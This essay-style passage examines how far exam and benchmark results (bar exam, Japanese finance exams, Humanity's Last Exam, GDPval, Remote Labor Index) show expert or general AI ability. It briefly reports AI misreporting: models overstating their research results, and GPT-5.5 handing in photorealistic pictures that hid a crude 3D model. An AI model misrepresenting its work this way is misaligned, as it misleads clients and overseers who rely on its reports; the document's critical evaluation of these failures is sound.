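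Nobody knows how well exam results predict an AI system's performance at work. Researchers would have to compare the two, as examiners can do for people. Without that comparison, a human pass rate is a poor guide to what an AI system's pass means.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over an AI system's exam results began in March 2023, when OpenAI announced that its newly released model GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers." Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out where that figure came from.

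The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer practical tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

The percentile was harder to verify. NCBE doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for this one. The nearest match that Martínez found was a chart from Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile among people who took that state's exam in February 2019. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and people retaking the exam score much lower than people taking it for the first time. Against other groups, GPT-4 ranked lower:

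| Compared with | Overall | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution around an average of 287.6, and removed everyone below 270 to estimate the scores of those who passed. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile for GPT-4's overall rank in that group, slightly above the 45th in his detailed results.)

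The 15th percentile for written work is probably somewhat too low. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270. But some people pass with a lower written score because they do well on the multiple-choice questions, and including them would raise GPT-4's rank.

GPT-4's written score may have been too high. Some of the researchers who ran the simulated exam were lawyers, and they graded the answers by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. They did not have the official grading guidelines or the training that bar graders receive. Independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave equal or higher grades, but they apparently had no official guidelines either. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile.

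Which row of the table to use depends on what the percentile is for. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. That seems right, because nobody would judge a law graduate mainly against people who had already failed once.

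Martínez accepts that GPT-4 very probably passed, since its written score would have to be far off for it to have failed. But the pass is a problem for the argument from exams. If anyone who passes the bar can do a new lawyer's work, GPT-4 could already do it in 2023. Yet it ranked below average among July candidates on the half of the exam that most resembles that work. It also did badly on other writing tests, scoring between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a standard American exam in English literature for secondary-school pupils. *A Definition of AGI* later gave the same model an overall score of 27% on its measure of mental abilities.

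### Memorized questions and changed wording

GPT-4 also had an advantage over human candidates because it had learned from an enormous amount of text, probably including much of the relevant law. Martínez compares this to taking the bar exam "open-book", which people aren't allowed to do. The comparison is a little unfair, since human candidates memorize the law too, but none can memorize nearly as much.

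A more serious problem is contamination, which occurs when the training text includes the exam questions. The system's score may then reflect memory of particular answers, which won't help with a new client's problem.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a check for contamination in computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original version, but only 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws could be harder to exploit. Astra still scored far higher than Sol on the newer flaws, so its improvement was real. But the perfect score alone would have been a very misleading guide to how well Astra handles new flaws.

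A model with internet access can also look up the answers. According to an online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions when it tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on the exam of that name. Another Claude model then read the transcripts, and runs that had looked up answers were counted as wrong. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

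Even on questions a model hasn't seen, its score can depend on how the tester words the request. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the bar exam with only "Please answer the following question" before each item, and it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed the exam, the first score would rank at the 48th percentile and the second at the 82nd. A change in instructions probably wouldn't move a law graduate's rank that much.

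More recent models still have trouble with variations on easy questions. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but on average they got every question right in 85.8% of families.

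Occasional slips account for most of this fall, without any special sensitivity to wording. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right about 89% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining wrong answers also involved interpreting something visual rather than reading. The slips still matter for professional work, because a high exam mark can hide a failure rate that would be unacceptable in somebody filling out hundreds of prescriptions.

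### Current results on professional exams

Testing models on exams held after their training ended largely avoids contamination. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses 321 questions from six Japanese financial exams held between May and August 2026, after the reported training cutoff of every model tested. The models answered without tools. The table gives the percentage scores of the two best models and of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with publicly released weights.

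| Exam | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant, first stage | 97.1 | 96.8 | 84.2 |
| Tax accountant | 79.4 | 73.7 | 48.1 |
| Financial planner, written part | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.7 |
| Bank counter services | 100.0 | 99.0 | 90.9 |
| Nissho bookkeeping | 100.0 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| Zensho bookkeeping | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.9 |

These are excellent results, and memorized answers can't explain them. They are also evidence that models have learned the specialized rules of a financial system that few English-language tests cover. Sugiura and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge and that calculation errors were rare. Most models improved when they could search the web.

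The weakest results were on the tax accountant exam, the only one of the six made up entirely of essays and long calculations. This format may be the reason, since GPT-4 also did worse on the written half of the bar exam than on the multiple-choice half, but the tax exam may instead be harder because it covers nine separate areas of tax law. Actual tax work seems to be harder still. On *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's own benchmark of tax work from client records, Astra met a strict standard in only 4.8% of attempts and the best model in 10.8%.

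The high scores also cover less than the exam names suggest. The accountancy exam is only the first screening stage for a qualification, and Sugiura and colleagues left out the practical part of the financial planning exam. The Zensho bookkeeping exam is mainly for pupils at commercial high schools. A model that did well on all six exams would still not meet the full requirements for some of these professions.

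The third premise requires passes in *every* field. Besides the missing results, many kinds of expertise have no licensing exam. Nobody needs a licence to write a history book, run a farm or manage a theatre. Most of the exams that do exist ask candidates to read a self-contained problem and choose or write an answer within a few hours. Passing a hundred such exams would demonstrate knowledge of a hundred subjects but ability at only a few kinds of task, and a system's breadth depends on the range of both.

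### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest exam in wide use, though no profession gives it. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize fund helped attract them. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm are closed, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. Every question has a short answer that a grader can check.

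Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and a question could go forward only if the models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these in two rounds. The organizers also kept some questions private to detect models trained too closely on the public ones.

Because of this selection, the exam samples difficult questions that the models of 2024 got wrong and doesn't represent what any field requires. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that a model knows 57% of what experts know. The very low first scores, such as 8.0% for OpenAI's o1, were partly a result of the design. By February 2026 the best result was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields.

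In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, and Astra scored 64%. Both models got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Opus 5.5 got only 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra only 50%. Much of what they still lack seems to be obscure knowledge, such as facts about a hummingbird's tendons, which has little to do with whether a system is generally intelligent.

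Models may lose some points because of errors in the exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the original exam's physics questions and found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who made no mistakes would therefore score about 84% on those questions. The sample included only text questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate in other subjects could be quite different. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic check of the exam, also classifies faults in the questions, such as missing information and ambiguous wording.

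Phan and colleagues write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, and knowledge at the frontier of science. But it "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or 'artificial general intelligence.'" They say the test may be the last academic exam that models will need, but is far from the last benchmark. The version published in *Nature* a year later has a more modest title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

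Astra's record suggests that the academic exam can also underrate a system. Astra misses more than a third of the questions, yet it helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on a recent bound of 240. People who fail exams in a subject rarely advance it, which is another reason to be careful about reading a machine's marks as if they were a person's.

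### The case for exams

Exams still have advantages as evidence. Specialists write them, and a good exam covers much more of a field than a few impressive demonstrations could. Candidates answer the same questions under the same rules. Sugiura and colleagues note that regular new editions provide fresh questions. Professional exams also existed long before language models, so no AI company designed them to make its product look good.

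Professional exams are also hard to pass by luck. Someone who guessed on 200 questions with four options each would get 50 right on average. The chance of getting 100 or more right is less than one in a trillion.

The strongest argument for using exams to judge AI systems is consistency. Societies rely on exams when deciding whom to trust with a patient's health or a defendant's freedom. If a pass counts as evidence of a person's ability, ignoring a machine's pass may seem like prejudice. Most doubts about exams also apply to people, who practise on old papers, forget what they crammed and sometimes do the job badly after passing.

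This argument does show that exam results are some evidence of expertise. An AI system that does well on fresh exams in many fields must have a great deal of usable knowledge, and the results in Japanese finance are hard to explain any other way. Failures are also evidence, since a system that couldn't pass a bar exam under fair conditions would have a poor claim to be an expert lawyer. But consistency doesn't require drawing the same conclusion from the same score when the other evidence differs. A hospital wouldn't hire a person who had passed every written medical exam but had never met a patient, and it would treat that person and an AI system alike by asking both for more evidence.

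*Building a Better Bar*, which is about human candidates, favours written tasks that resemble a lawyer's work. It also suggests judging candidates partly on their performance in legal clinics, where students help real clients under supervision. These assessments would directly test some of the abilities that examiners now take for granted in people but can't assume in a machine.

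## From exam answers to professional work

The writer of an exam question has already decided what the problem is, collected the relevant facts and removed most of the irrelevant ones. In professional work, these steps are often the hardest. A client who asks a lawyer to draft a contract may need advice against signing anything, and a patient who complains of tiredness may not think to mention a new medicine. The professional has to find the real problem and ask for any missing information. They then have to complete work that can take weeks, catch the mistakes in it and take responsibility for the result.

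*XYEval* (2026) tests one small part of this by adding misleading suggestions to requests, much as a client might insist on the wrong cause of a software fault. It tests agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. On three benchmarks, two about repairing software and one about customer service, five models did worse with the bad advice in 14 of 15 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 90.0% to 75.5% on one of the software tests. The drop shows that the models' usual scores depend on requests that don't mislead them, but not that the models are worse than a typical engineer, since people follow bad advice too.

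### Tacit knowledge

Some of what experts know is tacit, meaning they use it but can't fully put it into words. An accountant looking through a small firm's books may sense that something is wrong before finding out what. If a trainee asks how, the accountant might mention too many round numbers, or a supplier who always bills on a Friday. A trainee who applied those clues as rules would accuse many honest firms and miss some dishonest ones, because the accountant is also drawing on hundreds of other sets of books, on what is normal in that trade, and on how the owner sounded on the phone.

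A program trained on text may still have tacit knowledge. Native speakers can't state most of the rules of their own grammar, yet language models follow those rules very well after seeing enough examples. A model can probably learn a skill that nobody can explain if the skill leaves enough traces in its training data. But an owner's tone of voice and the unwritten habits of a particular office leave few traces in text. Exams mostly miss this kind of knowledge as well, because examiners have to write down what they will give marks for.

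### Medical advice and the people who need it

Even when a model has the right knowledge, the person who needs it may not benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults, led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

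Three groups each had help from a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

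| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models therefore lost an average of about 26 percentage points because no relevant condition came up in the conversation. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions when working alone and had the highest figure in conversation, but the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.

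Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only 34% of these suggestions were correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones. The models also made mistakes in their advice. For example, two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

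The models' exam scores poorly predicted how well participants did when using them. The models mostly passed on 236 medical licensing-style questions covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got that scenario right.

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and finding out is a normal part of a doctor's job, so blaming the participants because the models had the answers is a weak objection to the study. A stronger one is that no group of participants consulted a human doctor over the same kind of chat. A doctor limited to typed messages might also have missed a good deal, so the study can't show how far the models fell short of a doctor.

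The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The old models could already name about 95% of the conditions, so more medical knowledge would hardly help with that, though it could help with choosing a course of action. Most of the improvement would have to come from better conversations. OpenAI reports that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, the skill those 16 conversations needed.

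The second loss may be harder to fix because it depends on whether people understand and trust what they read. Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

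Newer models would probably narrow the gap, but only another trial with real people could show by how much. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other researchers have built benchmarks from paid work. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI project, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. Another is to write a report on an insurance claim based on two investigators' notes. The tasks take an expert about seven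 hours on average.

Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's on 220 of these tasks, without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research group Epoch AI. Two equally good experts who tied 14% of the time would each match or beat the other in 57% of comparisons, so 74% is clearly better than parity.

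More recent models have results on a third-party version, GDPval-AA. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA. Elo is a relative scale borrowed from chess. In the edition that Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares models only with each other, so a high rating there doesn't show how a model compares with human experts.

AI agents look much less capable in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients, including architectural drawings, product animations, music and video games. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's.

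The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in 2025. Evaluators rejected videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and houses that changed shape from one picture to the next. About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some had several of these faults. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the success rate had reached 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives the same results, which predate Astra.

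| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Professionals write them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Test of success | At least as good as an expert's version | At least as good, and acceptable to a client |
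| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

### Why the two scores are so far apart

The same model, GPT-5.2, scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so the different dates don't explain the gap. It did run with a lower reasoning setting on the Remote Labor Index.

The greater length of the freelance projects doesn't seem to explain the gap in results. If each hour of human work carried a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, an agent would complete about 70% of seven-hour tasks and only 23% of 29-hour tasks. Success rates would then also fall as the freelance projects got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that they stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Agents finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a video game, which a professional can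 do quickly.

The kind of work seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, where language models are strongest. Many freelance projects require the agent to look at a 3D model from several sides, or listen to a recording, and then fix what is wrong in specialized software. The original test setup also limited the agents. Brand and Burnham report that it had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. The newer tests allow up to 24 hours and provide more than 30 professional applications, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better conditions rather than better models.

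Neither score estimates the share of human work that AI can do. An average over 44 occupations can hide several in which a model does badly, so a high average doesn't establish expert-level performance in every field. Human experts also grade only five GDPval tasks per occupation.

Tasks in both benchmarks also come with complete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people, and found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

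### Unfinished tasks and messy offices

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) draws on more than 250 industry experts and covers 55 kinds of non-physical work. Agents must carry out long tasks with checkable results, such as laying out a circuit board, finding out why a payment system is failing or calculating legal fees from a billing register. When it came out in June 2026, agents on average fully completed fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

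The current version has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from a company that helps to fund the benchmark, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in November 2026:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

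OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra, which matches neither column, probably because it used a different version or scoring rule. The gap between the columns shows how often agents do much of a task without finishing it. A client may find a legal bill with one wrong total worse than no bill, because somebody has to find the error. But part of the gap could be harmless, since a strict grader can fail work over a detail that a client would overlook.

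The public set also covers the 55 kinds of work thinly, with an average of about two tasks for each. It has two tasks in law and one in the social sciences. Passing all of them would be very little evidence that an agent could replace a lawyer.

Some benchmarks include the irrelevant material that a clean task description leaves out. APEX-Agents takes its tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the agent has to find the relevant documents among half-finished projects and files about other clients. Professionals need about two hours per task, much less than for GDPval, yet the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. But the designers deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so the result may understate how well agents would do ordinary office work.

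Snorkel AI also lists a test of insurance underwriting from incomplete evidence, on which the best model scores 30.5%. On MBABench 2.0, which involves building financial models in spreadsheets, Astra leads with 15.8% when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but scores 7.9% in ChatGPT.

### Noticing errors and answering for them

A professional who hands over bad work usually has some idea that it is bad. Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the agents' failures occurred because they could not check their own work and fix the mistakes. Newer tests of the Remote Labor Index therefore add a second agent as a critic. It opens the files, compares them with the client's instructions and sends the work back until it finds nothing more to correct or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improves results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their work.

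AI judges have the same weakness. The researchers built one and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched human verdicts overall. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects included a bathroom redesign, for which the client had asked for photorealistic pictures. The pictures looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made them with an image generator, and the 3D model they were supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who trusted the pictures wouldn't have discovered the problem until they opened the model, perhaps after paying.

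An architect who did this could lose clients and perhaps a licence. Taking responsibility involves a legal status as well as a way of behaving, and an AI system currently lacks that status however well it behaves. It seems unfair to count this against its abilities, because a law could grant the status without any change to the system. The behaviour is a fairer test, and it includes admitting mistakes, refusing to sign off on doubtful work and warning the client in time. There has been progress on admitting mistakes. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, Astra was about a third as likely as its predecessor to misstate what it could do. Doing well on that test still falls short of the judgement of a good architect, who would also advise the client against the bathroom.

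### Famous theorems and ordinary research

The most impressive evidence of expert performance by AI comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to OpenAI, Astra has also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, including a term that had not changed for more than 80 years.

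AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the best mathematicians had failed to do, so it can now contribute to work well above the level of a typical expert. But Alpöge guided much of the approach, so the proof is a joint achievement of a person and a model. Proving a precisely stated conjecture is also only one part of a mathematician's work. Here, Riemann had posed the question 167 years earlier, and Lean could confirm beyond doubt that the proof was correct.

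AI research has been a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two human studies that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting studies.

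The lack of a proof checker can't fully explain why the models struggled, because Epoch AI's task also had a measurable goal and they could run experiments to see how close they were. The cause may be that experiments give slower and noisier feedback than Lean does, or that the models chose poor ideas to test.

The comparison also measures Sol against a higher standard than typical expert performance. Epoch AI picked a method that had worked, so the score of 15% shows that Sol fell short of one successful team. Most human researchers who tried to match that method would probably fail too. The rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are closer to an ordinary professional standard, although human researchers often have papers rejected too.

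Agents appear to do better when the goal is narrower. Clark (2026) describes FrontierML in *Import AI 481*, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to build a model for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more money. In 28% of attempts, agents went beyond adjusting settings and either added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch. Tasks like these make up much of the daily work of AI research.

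On a strict reading of Kurzweil's standard, a system that failed only at AI research would not qualify, whatever it had proved in mathematics. There is some evidence that current systems fall short, but it is limited. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested only three research problems in total, and newer models have since overtaken some of those they used.

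## Many separate skills or one general ability

Two AI systems could perform at expert level in every field for different reasons. Developers might have trained one of them in one field after another, such as contract law, organic chemistry and crop rotation. The other might have a single ability that works in any field, much as a gifted student could have gone into either law or chemistry. Both systems would meet the expert-in-every-field definition, which specifies the breadth and level of performance but not where they come from.

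Whether a system has one general ability or many separate skills matters most for fields that nobody has tested. Expert work in ten fields is a good reason to expect it in an eleventh if a single ability produces the results, but little reason if developers built each skill separately and left the eleventh out.

### Why people's test scores rise together

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that they use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities somebody has. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one test perfectly predict scores on another, and a correlation of 0 means that they don't help at all. The pattern Spearman noticed in school subjects also appears in almost every kind of mental test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like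 capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50 and then look for the same pattern in AI.

Here is an invented but fairly typical example with four tests:

| | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Remembering digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | | | 0.30 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could have produced a table like this. Here one factor, called *g*, is enough. Suppose *g* correlates 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with arithmetic, 0.6 with mental rotation and 0.5 with remembering digits. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with *g*. For vocabulary and arithmetic, that is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which matches the table, as do the products for the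 other five pairs.

Squaring 0.8 gives 0.64, so *g* accounts for 64% of the differences in vocabulary scores. The average over all four tests is about 44%, within the usual human range of 40% to 50%. Real tables never fit this neatly, so the software finds the closest fit. It may also add smaller factors for groups of tests that still correlate after accounting for *g*. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges such groups in a hierarchy.

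Because scores rise together, you can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the average of five tests correlates at about 0.65 with a sixth that the person hasn't taken. Krakauer notes that *g* also predicts results at school and performance at work. Employers rely on this pattern when they infer a broad ability from a handful of results.

### Correlation without a common cause

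Krakauer separates the statistics behind *g* from the claim that *g* is something in the head that makes people good at tests. The correlations between test scores are well established, but psychologists still dispute whether any single capacity causes them.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, offered a rival explanation in 1916. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated processes and each test drew on 50 of them at random, any two tests would share about 25 processes, giving a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis of a dozen such tests would produce a general factor that accounts for half of the differences between people, even though probably no single process is used in every test.

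Other theories reach a similar result in different ways. In one, abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In these theories, *g* is like a share index, which rises when most shares rise but doesn't cause any of them to rise.

Correlations alone can't show whether *g* has one cause or many. Supporters of a single cause can reply that different sets of tests produce almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95. But Thomson's 100 processes would produce the same result, since any large set of tests draws on nearly all of them.

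A general factor also describes differences within a group, so finding one does not show that the group's members have broad or high-level abilities. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer. A dog that does well on one test tends to do well on others, but dogs still can't do most human intellectual work. Conversely, a skill that everyone in a group has perfected contributes nothing to *g* because scores on it don't vary, so a set of AI systems that were all flawless at everything would have no general factor.

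Gignac and a colleague, Eva Szodorai, nevertheless proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the positive correlations themselves, at any level of performance. That would match how psychologists use "general", but it would also allow a group of chatbots that perform poorly to have AGI, which is clearly not what Kurzweil or Huang meant.

### Factor analyses of language models

To find out whether AI systems have a general factor, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share their models. Many of the models were near-copies, which could have inflated the correlations, so the researchers kept only 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, health and European history.

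Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. For example, models that were good at arithmetic word problems tended to be good at European history (a correlation of 0.68). A general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models, more than is usual for people.

Better tests may be part of the reason. Many had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or bored, so chance affected the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, and none measured spatial ability. But their similarity can't be the whole explanation, because even the purely verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

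Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence because they worried that it might reflect achievement, meaning what a system has already learned, rather than an ability to handle new problems. A pupil who had memorized the textbooks for every subject would get high marks in all of them without being especially clever. They recall a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Detterman wanted experts to write a new set of IQ tests for the machine. In the harder version, its programmers could not supply any data or methods afterwards, so it would have to organize the information itself. Krakauer says Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor reflects achievement, but they left the question open.

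Later analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results from Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Differences that the largest factor accounts for |
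|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal component analysis, a related method that tends to give higher figures when there are few tests. With five benchmarks, the largest component would account for at least 20% of the differences even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

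The choice of tests can also change the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes its single factor partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI found that model rankings correlated almost as strongly between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks in the same category, with median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively.

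### Size, date and training

A strong general factor can appear even when abilities have no direct connection. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Newer language models are likewise usually larger, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and developers use more computing power to train them. If scores on two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Factor analysis would then find a "general ability" that reflected only model size.

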